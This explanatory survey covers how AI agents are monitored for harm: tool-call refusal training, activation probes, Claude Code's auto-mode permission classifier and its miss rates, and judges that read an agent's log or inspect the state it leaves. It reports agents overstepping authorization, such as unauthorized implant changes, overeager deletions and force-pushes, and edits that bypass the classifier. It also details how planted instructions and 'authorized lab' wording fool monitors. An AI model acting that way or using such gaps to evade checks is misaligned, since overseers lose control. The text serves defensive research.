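Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that models produce text and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the text. If the processes were completely separate, training a model to refuse in text would not change its calls. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested this with seven open-weight models that could fetch a web page. Before any extra training, 33.6% of the models' calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal.

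They trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The examples contained no tools. They then tested the models on 296 different harmful requests, and on harmless requests to summarize the same pages:

| Model | Calls on harmful requests, before | After | Calls on harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
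| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, the training carried over to tool calls and left harmless use almost intact. Llama-3.2-3B lost some of its harmless calls as well. The last three results are weak evidence about refusal, because Qwen began repeating tool-call text and the other two models stopped using the tool. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with one set of settings, so a different setup might have worked on more of them. The first three results are evidence against complete separation, but those models still made 28% to 51% of the calls they should have withheld.

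The same study shows that tool calls can be a poor proxy too. The tool only read web pages, so the harm was in the answers. Before training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, by far the lowest rate of the seven models. But when it made no call, it often answered from memory, and 64.5% of those answers were harmful. Counting calls alone would make it look like the safest model, although its overall rate of harmful answers was the third highest.

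### Monitors that read internal states

Since models retain information about harm even when they act, a monitor might read it from their activations. Such a monitor, called a probe, is usually a small classifier trained on activations labeled safe or unsafe. It can be fast because the model has already done most of the computation.

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, built a probe called TACIT for whole trajectories. It does not read the agent's own activations. A separate language model processes the record of the run, and TACIT classifies that model's activations. The researchers trained it on labeled runs from six safety benchmarks and compared it with guard models, which read the same record and write a verdict. The scores below are averages over the benchmarks of macro-F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100:

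| Detector | Tested on new runs from the six benchmarks | Tested on a benchmark absent from TACIT's training |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B, the best guard model | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, simplest version | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, best version | 86.2 | 65.7 |

TACIT's large lead in the first column came mostly from training on the right examples. When Jiao and Anderson retrained the underlying model on the same runs and had it write a verdict, it scored 84.2. On an unfamiliar benchmark, TACIT's lead over the best guard shrank to less than 5 points.

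Reading activations did help in one controlled comparison. The researchers took pairs of runs with identical messages and an identical final tool call. In the safe version of one pair, the tool's definition named its two parameters "username" and "password". In the unsafe version, the parameters were named "u" and "p" and had no descriptions, so the definition didn't show which one should receive the secret. Three guard models' verdicts were no better than chance at telling such pairs apart. A direction in the activations ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guards and up to 98% in general-purpose models. It responded very little when the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called.

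But the call in the unsafe version was the same, and nobody ran it again to see whether anything went wrong. The label therefore marks a hazard, the confusing tool definition, and not a failure. Similarly, a refund tool with no stated unit is hazardous even when the agent happens to send the right amount. TACIT's score estimates whether a run resembles those labeled unsafe in six benchmarks, each with its own policy. TACIT's best version had its two lowest scores, 76.9 and 72.7, on the two benchmarks where the label depended on checking whether the agent had carried out an unsafe action.

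In one run, a patient asked an agent to optimize the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changed them without authorization. TACIT's score was already 0.81, above its threshold of 0.5, when the agent had only received the request. An alarm at that point could have prevented the change, but the agent might still have refused or asked a doctor. Jiao and Anderson point out that the same early evidence occurs in runs that end safely.

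### Harm or a correlate of harm

A tester can find out whether a probe detects harm or only a dangerous topic by holding the topic fixed. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) did this with 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same subject, such as deploying malware and analyzing it after an attack. Schwarz trained probes for five models on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless requests, where the probes separated the two almost perfectly. On the matched pairs, with the same thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

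The probes had learned to detect dangerous subjects rather than harmful intentions. The two mostly occur together in ordinary datasets, so the probes score well there. They fail for security researchers and content moderators, who routinely work on dangerous subjects without harmful intentions.

Better training examples can partly fix this problem. A probe that Nawal and colleagues built to flag harmful calls at first flagged 91% to 100% of harmless requests on the same topics. After they added harmless requests like these to its training data, it caught at least 98% of harmful calls with 5% false alarms. A simple classifier that used only the request's text did about as well, so the activations added nothing beyond the text on this task.

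More training cannot supply information that the model never received. A model computes its activations from its input, so by the data-processing inequality a probe can extract no more information about a particular user than the input and the model's training contain. Whether a user has permission to test a company's network is often recorded elsewhere. If two users send the same words, one with permission and one without, the activations will be the same for both.

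Newer probes also depend on labels. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads the deployed model's activations as it processes each word or word fragment. With both set to flag at most 5% of harmless runs in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. A language model judge labeled the training and test data, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that judge's reading of a policy. The judge left a passage unlabeled when its reasoning could lead to different verdicts, so the score excludes some of the most ambiguous cases.

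A correlate can still be worth measuring if designers treat it as a correlate. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that detect situations in which a mistake could do significant harm, whether or not anyone has made one. The paper proposes using them as a first filter that takes little compute and passes suspicious cases to a slower check that takes more. For a request to open a patient's record, the second check would have to look up whether the requester is allowed to see it.

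## Claude Code's auto mode: judging a command without seeing what it will affect

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for permission before most of these actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post from Anthropic, reports that programmers approved 93% of the requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them. Auto mode passes the decision to a second language model, called the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so it often has to judge a command without knowing what the command will affect.

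Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch what it calls overeager behavior, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, and honest mistakes about what an action will affect. Its log of past incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository.

### Actions that skip the classifier

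Most actions never reach the classifier:

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, and commands that the user's own narrow rules allow | Allowed without a check |
| Writing and editing files inside the project folder | Allowed without a check |
| Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file changes elsewhere | Sent to the classifier |

Auto mode suspends broad user rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let almost any program run unchecked. It exempts edits inside the project because checking them would slow routine coding, and programmers can review and reverse them with version control.

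The exemption uses the type of tool as a proxy for danger. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, and delete branches or stored files. Most of the requests were deliberately vague. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that skipped the classifier, and 51 of those exceeded what the user had authorized. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects, which had the same effect. The researchers had put these files inside the project folder, so such edits may be less common in other projects.

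### Two stages and their error rates

The classifier first answers only yes or no, without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it chooses to block, a second stage begins. The same model reads the same material again, reasons about it, and makes the final decision. Anthropic published these results in March, when the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Real actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
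|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. A 17% miss rate means missing about nine of the 52, and with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

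The second stage can clear an action the first stage flagged, but it cannot flag a new one. The first stage therefore accounts for 6.6 of the 17 percentage points of misses, and the second for the other 10.4. This means the first stage flagged about three in five of the missed overeager actions, and the second stage cleared them after reasoning. But the second stage also cut false alarms by a factor of about 20. In a session with 200 ordinary actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 17, and the two together about one.

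A mistaken block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

### What the classifier does not read

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that a file is its own. It removes tool results because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker, which could mislead the classifier. A separate filter scans tool results before the agent reads them.

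The classifier got worse at catching overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's prose and the tool results, possibly because the longer record was harder to read and contained more of the agent's own framing. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for because it didn't have their messages.

The classifier's inputs have a drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123. The agent may have found that identifier by listing the user's jobs, or it may have invented it. The classifier can read the command that requested the list but not the list itself, so the two cases form a critical pair. Anthropic's policy is to block a cancellation when the agent has guessed which job the user meant. This prevents some mistakes,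 but it also stops the agent when the guess is right.

OpenAI gives the equivalent monitor for its coding agent, Codex, more information. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, and can look things up itself, though it rarely does. The paper reports that this reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's classifier stopped 83% of 52 real overeager actions, but the two companies used different cases, so we can't tell from these figures which set of inputs is better.

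### Consent as something to measure

The same deletion can be a disaster or exactly what the user wanted, so the classifier also has to estimate what the user agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server and can erase other people's work. The user approved a cleanup, but not overwriting the history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one.

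The nurse at UCSF made a similar mistake when she took the match between the pills and the order as reassurance about the dose. In both cases the evidence was real but supported a narrower conclusion. The classifier had the user's words and could have detected that they did not mention a force push, so these misses were errors of judgment rather than the result of missing input. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

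Anthropic's documentation from late 2026 makes the rules for consent explicit. The user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action, and the user must say if it should also cover later ones.

Stricter rules don't help when the user's instructions leave the limits unclear. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the classifier reviewed 160 actions. It allowed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authorization and blocked 31.9% of those that did not. When the file edits that bypassed the classifier are included, auto mode missed 81.0% of unauthorized actions. This is consistent with Anthropic's 17% because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from everyday work.

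In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated why such misses happen. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The three agents attempted 143 actions that the benchmark's answer key classed as out of scope. Of these, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit.

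The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted owner, environment and part of the system, and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's classifier improved greatly:

| Claude Code | Original request | Permitted scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved | 67% | 8% |
| Authorized actions blocked | 42% | 2% |

Only 24 of the out-of-scope actions came from Claude Code, and the classifier's decisions varied between runs. It had approved 54% of the same actions in the original run. The added sentences were also complete and correct because they came from the answer key, whereas a real user might forget a restriction. Still, the sentences also helped the agents. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, none attempted an out-of-scope action.

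Yang and colleagues also tested whether tool results would help. Nine models judged the recorded actions from all three agents under a common procedure, with these average miss rates:

| | Without tool results | With tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 58% | 62% |
| Permitted scope stated | 9% | 2% |

Tool results helped only when the monitor also had a rule to apply to them. The effect was largest for commands that cancelled a job by its identifier. With the scope stated but no tool results, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, because a monitor can't apply a rule such as "only Alex's jobs" when its input doesn't show who owns job abc123. Adding the results reduced the misses to 4%.

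This may partly explain why Anthropic saw no benefit from tool results, if users in its test cases rarely stated their limits. But Yang and colleagues planted no instructions in the tool results, so their experiment does not measure the risk that led Anthropic to remove those results.

Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rule. When the researchers sent the original requests to stronger models, Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many actions as before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

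### The same command with different effects

Even when the user's permission is clear, the text of a command may not show what it will do. Pushing code uploads it to a repository. This is routine if the repository is private, but if it is public, the same command can publish a company's confidential code. The command "git reset --hard", which returns a project to a saved version, does little harm if the programmer has saved everything, but it can destroy a day's unsaved work.

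A classifier that reads only the command has to treat both resets alike. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes giving the classifier the missing information. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now runs "git status" and reports to the classifier whether the project contains any. Claude Code's own software collects this information, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's description or read arbitrary tool results. The check only detects unsaved work, and the classifier still has to judge whether the user is willing to lose it.

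The August post also describes a check on whether a push would go to a public, private or trusted repository. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, when Claude Code itself sends the request to the classifier, the classifier treats a repository as private unless the host and name, or other evidence such as a message from the user, suggest otherwise. The agent can look up the repository's visibility, but that alone does not give the classifier the answer. A public repository with an unrevealing name can therefore be treated as private. This matters mainly for confidential code and documents, because separate rules against uploading passwords and other secrets apply to private repositories too.

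A script may delete whatever folder a variable names. If the variable's value appears nowhere in the conversation, Claude Code's classifier blocks the deletion. The agent can then retry with the folder's actual path written out, which puts the missing information in the command itself.

Some evidence suggests that the added context helped. The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode on synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic added repository visibility, git status and new rules for handling data. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic made these changes together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

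Checks designed for particular commands cannot cover every program a command might start. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which runs instructions stored in a project file. The command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code with its entire history in another.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool. Auto mode, using an OpenAI model as its classifier, blocked the needed command in only 3.9% of the harmless tasks, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

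The researchers' alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment before approving it. A language model receives a short report of the files changed and the network connections attempted, then decides whether to keep the result or undo it. They compared this with giving the same model less information:

| What the model receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
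|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the model prevented harm largely by treating every task as suspect. When it predicted the effects, it prevented even more harm but did no better on the harmless tasks, because the predictions left it uncertain. When it observed the effects, it could distinguish most of the harmful tasks from their harmless twins.

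Running a command before judging it is safe only if its effects can be undone. Caper cuts off the network, so it can record an attempted push but cannot carry it out to see the result. The approach would also not show the effects of canceling a job on a shared cluster unless the designers simulated the cluster. Inspecting the state after the real action requires no simulation, but the job has already been canceled by then.

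### Auto mode and human approval

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August and supported the decision with a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

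The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. The published counts give the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change. The information they needed was on their screens, as it was for the UCSF staff who dismissed dose alerts, so the study is good evidence that people who approve long series of requests stop reading them.

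It is weaker evidence about how programmers protect their own work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Real users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic, but most of those requests are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they may review more carefully when a decision seems to matter.

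The choice of commands also favored a monitor that reads text, because their danger was clear from the wording. The study did not test a reset that is dangerous only because of unsaved work, which a programmer may remember but a classifier without the git status cannot detect. The researchers had also substituted the dangerous commands for the original ones, so users had probably said little that could be mistaken for consent to them. Such statements were the main source of misses in March.

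The 89% also does not measure false alarms, since a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false alarm rate came from the earlier test, which used different actions and an earlier version of auto mode.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and habits. The comparison also leaves out harmful sessions that the safety systems never flagged.

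In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backward for people who carefully review every action. In August, it still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. A careful reviewer needs the same facts as the classifier. For example, before approving a reset, the programmer should see which unsaved files it would discard, because the command does not list them.

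## Judging harm from an agent's log or from the state it leaves

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a slide deck to a mailing group. The agent sends the right deck to the right group, and its log shows a routine internal email. But one member of the group has an address outside the company, so the agent has leaked the deck. The log would look the same if every member worked at the company, so a monitor can detect the leak only by checking the membership list.

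*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) uses this invented example to introduce an experiment comparing language models that judge harm by reading an agent's trajectory with language models that inspect the environment state it leaves. These judges worked only after the agent had finished, whereas Claude Code gives its classifier a few facts about the state before a command runs.

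### What each judge could read

The experiment had three main judges:

| Judge | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory judge | The task, the agent's tool calls and its final message | One call to the model |
| State judge | Whatever it finds with tools that read the environment but cannot change it | A search over many calls |
| Combined judge | The trajectory and the same kind of tools | A search over many calls |

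The state judge never received the agent's tool calls or final message. It first listed the harms that might have occurred and the evidence that would show each one, then searched for that evidence. Earlier judges, such as those in *AJ-Bench* (2026), also used tools to inspect an environment, but they checked whether an agent had completed its task. Setia and colleagues knew of no such judge that looked for harm.

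Within each environment, the judges used the same model and the same definition of harm. However, the state judge planned and carried out a search while the trajectory judge answered once, so some of the state judge's advantage may come from the extra work.

### The test environments

Two of the three environments come from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the collection of attacks that Sankar and colleagues also used to test LeanGuard. In one, the agent has a command line and a file system, and the harms include stealing files and recording keystrokes. In the other, it uses a web browser, and the harms include stealing passwords and tampering with saved payment cards. Setia and colleagues varied many of the tasks so that the agent caused the same harm in another way, for example by copying a stolen file to a different folder.

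The third environment, OS-Harm, consists of recorded runs on a desktop computer. In some, the user asks for something harmful, in others, an attacker has planted instructions in the data, and in the rest, the agent may do harm by mistake.

| Environment | Runs | Harmful runs | How the researchers established harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 150 | 61 | People had labeled the recorded trajectories |
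| File system | 45 | 44 | A separate check inspected the live system with administrator access |
| Browser | 75 | 22 | A program searched all the stored data and compared it with the original |

The OS-Harm labels favor the trajectory judge because people assigned them by reading the trajectory. If a harm was visible only in the state, they probably labeled the run harmless, and a correct alarm from the state judge would count as false. OS-Harm also has no live machine to inspect, so the state judge read recorded screens and the files present at the start.

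A judge could decline to give a verdict if it did not find the evidence it needed. Setia and colleagues excluded such runs from the comparison instead of counting them as "no harm". *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, similarly treats a run with missing evidence as unresolved rather than safe.

This rule makes the state judge look too good in the browser, where it gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 runs. All 26 were harmless, and in 18 of them the judge had repeated the same query until the software stopped it. It raised no false alarms on the 27 harmless runs it did judge, but a user would still have to decide what to do about the other 26.

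### What the two judges caught

Both the trajectory judge and the state judge gave a verdict on all 127 harmful runs:

| Caught by | OS-Harm | File system | Browser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 33 | 28 | 5 | 66 |
| State judge alone | 6 | 11 | 16 | 33 |
| Trajectory judge alone | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 14 | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| Total | 61 | 44 | 22 | 127 |

Recall is the share of harmful runs that a judge catches:

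trajectory judge: (66 + 10) / 127 = 60%

state judge: (66 + 33) / 127 = 78%

at least one of them: (66 + 33 + 10) / 127 = 86%

These totals depend on the mix of environments, and which judge does better varies between them. In the browser, the state judge caught 95% of the harms and the trajectory judge only 23%. In the file system, the state judge caught 89% and the trajectory judge 68%. On OS-Harm, the trajectory judge caught slightly more, 67% to 64%, but a difference of two runs in 61 could easily be chance.

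The browser's log is less informative than a log of commands because a click doesn't show its effect. A command to copy a file includes the file's name and destination, so a judge reading it has a fair chance of recognizing theft. When the agent clicks "Save" on a form, the harm depends on what the form replaced, which the click doesn't show.

### Harms that only one source shows

In one browser run, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The log recorded that it had saved a card, which looks ordinary, but not that the user's own card was gone. This was one of 12 harms in which the agent damaged data stored in the browser. The trajectory judge missed all 12, and the state judge caught 11.

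The trajectory judge had the advantage when the harm was obeying an instruction. Of the ten harmful runs that only this judge caught, eight were OS-Harm runs in which the agent did something it should have refused but left the machine unchanged. Inspecting the machine afterwards would not reveal the harm. Three of those eight runs involved planted instructions. An agent that obeys a stranger's instruction in a document has shown that an attacker can control it, even if nothing changes this time.

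One of the other two solo catches is doubtful because the run may not have been harmful. It concerned altered entries in a file that directs network traffic, but the judges that inspected the state reported that the entries were there before the agent started, and the separate check's record matches their report.

Both judges missed some harms. In one run the agent installed a keylogger, which had not recorded anything when the state judge checked. In another it deleted documents, and the state judge could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. A list of the files that existed before the run would have solved that problem. The combined judge caught both harms.

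### Combining the two verdicts

OS-Harm is the only environment with enough harmless runs and verdicts to compare false alarms properly. Its figures show what happens when a tester combines the verdicts in different ways:

| Rule for flagging a run | Harmful runs flagged (of 61) | Harmless runs flagged (of 86) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory judge flags it | 41 | 6 |
| State judge flags it | 39 | 14 |
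| Either judge flags it | 47 | 15 |
| Both judges flag it | 33 | 5 |

Adding the state judge to the trajectory judge catches six more harmful runs and raises nine more false alarms. That may be worthwhile in a safety test, where harmful runs are common, but it isn't in everyday use. If 100 runs in 10,000 were harmful and the judges performed as they did on OS-Harm, the "either" rule would catch about 10 more harmful runs than the trajectory judge alone and flag about 1,040 more harmless ones.

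Requiring both judges to agree is worse here. It misses eight harms that the trajectory judge alone catches and avoids only one false alarm. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss with phone agents, using fixed rules about the phone's files and screen text alongside a model that judged screenshots. The F1 score fell from 70.2 when either could flag a run to 52.8 when both had to. The rules could detect a changed system file that no screenshot showed, and the model could recognize that the agent was handling bank details even though no system file had changed. If two monitors detect different harms, requiring them to agree discards most of what each detects.

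It would be better to send the runs on which the judges disagree to a person. The OS-Harm judges disagreed on 24 of 147 runs, of which 14 were harmful. If a reviewer judged all 24 correctly, the total number of harms caught would rise to 47, the same as under the "either" rule, but with 5 false alarms instead of 15. The reviewer would need both the log and access to the machine, because each of these runs had already misled a judge that lacked one of them. Another 14 harmful runs would still be missed because both judges passed them.

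### One judge with both sources

It might seem simpler to give one judge all the evidence. In theory this can't hurt, because an ideal judge could ignore whatever didn't help. It could also find harms that need both sources, such as a deletion that is only suspicious when the delete command and the missing file appear together. In practice the combined judge caught fewer harms than the two separate judges did between them:

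| Harms caught | Trajectory | State | Combined | Either separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, DeepSeek as judge (61 harms) | 41 | 39 | 42 | 47 |
| OS-Harm, GPT-4.1 as judge (30 harms) | 20 | 18 | 23 | 25 |
| File system (44 harms) | 30 | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| Browser (22 harms) | 5 | 21 | 20 | 21 |

Setia and colleagues conclude that the combined judge also misses more harms than the state judge. In their counts, this is true only in the browser, where the combined judge missed two harms and the state judge missed one. The combined judge missed fewer in the other three rows. It also falls only slightly short of the pair of separate judges, except on OS-Harm with DeepSeek.

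The stronger finding is that the state judge gathered more evidence than the combined judge. On the same 150 OS-Harm runs, with the same budget, the state judge made an average of 18.5 calls to gather evidence and the combined judge made 7.4. Setia and colleagues think that a judge stops investigating once it has an account of what happened. In one browser run involving a payment card, the state judge found the harm, but the combined judge, which had the trajectory, found none.

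Fewer calls need not mean a worse investigation. A judge can use the log to decide where to look, and on OS-Harm the combined judge had a tool that could return the agent's reasoning, its code and the screen in a single call. But a judge that relies on the log can miss what the log omits. In the deck example, a combined judge that accepts "sent to the team" as an answer has no reason to open the membership list. A designer could try requiring the judge to finish inspecting the state before it receives the log, but the experiment did not test this.

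The combined judge's shorter search saves time and money. With DeepSeek, the state judge cost 3.6 cents and took about two and a half minutes per OS-Harm run, while the combined judge cost 2.1 cents and took just over a minute and a half. With GPT-4.1, the state judge cost 51 cents per run and the combined judge cost 27. The researchers give no cost for the trajectory judge, but it makes only a single call, which should be much cheaper than either search.

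### Fixed checks of the state

Most safety tests that inspect the state use a fixed check, a short program that looks for one expected fact. For a stolen file, it might look for a copy called "access.log" in a particular folder. Such a check is fast and gives the same result every time, and persuasive text can't change that result. Chen and colleagues wrote one for every attack in their collection because they consider judges that read trajectories too easy to fool.

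The fixed checks caught 8 of the 44 harms in the file system and 15 of the 22 in the browser. In 8 of the file system runs, the agent put the stolen data in a different folder from the one specified in the check. The fixed checks caught none of these, the trajectory judge caught 4 and the state judge caught all 8. Setia and colleagues built many of the variants to change what the checks looked for, so these figures show how the checks fail but not how often agents would stray from the expected route on their own.

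Fixed checks do better when the designer knows the correct result in advance. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used them to test whether agents had completed desktop tasks, such as editing a document in a certain way. The checks agreed with human reviewers more closely than a language-model judge did, especially when success depended on fine details of the software's state. Fixed checks are harder to write for harm, because it can take forms that nobody listed.

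Even a check for task completion can miss some of the task's requirements. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task that required the agent to write a file-archiving program in C using several specified methods. The check looked for a running process with the right name, some output files and the right totals, so a program in another language that used none of those methods could have passed.

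A broader rule can cover routes that a narrow one misses. The rules in *OS-Sentinel* compare a digital fingerprint of the phone's system files before and after each step, so they can detect any change to the files they cover. They also flag harmless changes, because the fingerprint doesn't show whether the user wanted a change. When a user asked an agent to clear an app's cache to free up space, the rules classed this as a destructive operation.

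Testers can also use fixed rules for the harms they can specify and a language model for the rest. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SABER* with 13 models working as coding agents. In one task, a user asks the agent to clear old files for a single project, but one of the available tools deletes every project's files. The rules flag any call to that tool, however cautious the agent's final message sounds. Across all tasks, the rules identified 4,198 harmful runs and the language model identified 1,817 more, including some where several harmless-looking steps together caused harm.

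The language model could add violations but not dismiss any that the rules had found. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, has the same safeguard. Hu and colleagues had people review 360 of the runs that had gone to the language model, and the reviewers agreed with its label on 350. But the total of 6,015 harmful runs includes only those that the rules or the model flagged, so it leaves out any that both missed.

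### Wording that makes a harmful action look authorized

Another weakness of the trajectory as evidence is that the agent and whoever gives the instructions each write part of it. Setia and colleagues tested whether wording alone could mislead the trajectory judge. They gave an agent two tasks that involved copying private files, in five versions each, and ran each version three times. They varied the text around the copying command but kept the command itself identical.

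The trajectory judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs when the instructions asked for a short confirmation that the operation had complied with the request. It caught the harm in 1 of 6 runs when the instructions also said that the agent was working in an isolated lab under the lead security engineer, during an authorized procedure. The state judge and the combined judge caught the harm in all 30 runs.

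This drop is suggestive but not statistically significant (p = 0.24). On one task the judge went from catching all three runs to catching none, which gives p = 0.10, the lowest p-value possible when comparing three runs with three. The experiment was too small to settle the question.

The judge's explanations are consistent with this. In the file system and browser, the judge mentioned that the agent had followed instructions in 16 of its 31 misses, compared with 1 of its 35 correct alarms. These counts come from a search for key phrases, so they show what the judge wrote, not necessarily why it reached its verdict. It mentioned an authorized environment about as often in misses as in correct alarms.

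The state judge's steadiness would be a drawback if a security engineer really had authorized the copying. The copying would then be legitimate, but a judge that looks only at the copied files would presumably still flag it. To tell authorized copying from unauthorized copying, a judge would need a record of the authorization from somewhere other than the agent's instructions.

### Inspecting after the event

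An inspection after the run cannot stop the deck from reaching the outside address. It can also come too early, as with the keystroke recorder, or too late, if the agent has copied a file elsewhere and then deleted the copy. *V³AST-Bench* lets verified harm outweigh any later repair, so the agent gets no credit for such cleanup, but the tester still needs evidence of the harm from before the repair.

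Setia and colleagues suggest running their state judge once on a set of safety tests to find harms that the fixed checks miss, and then writing new checks for them. For example, after finding the outsider in the mailing group, a company could have its email software look up the members of every group before sending a confidential file, and hold the message if any address is outside the company. They do not propose running the judge continuously, because it is expensive and its behavior varies between runs. They used only one agent model in each environment and did not repeat the judges' verdicts to see whether they were stable.
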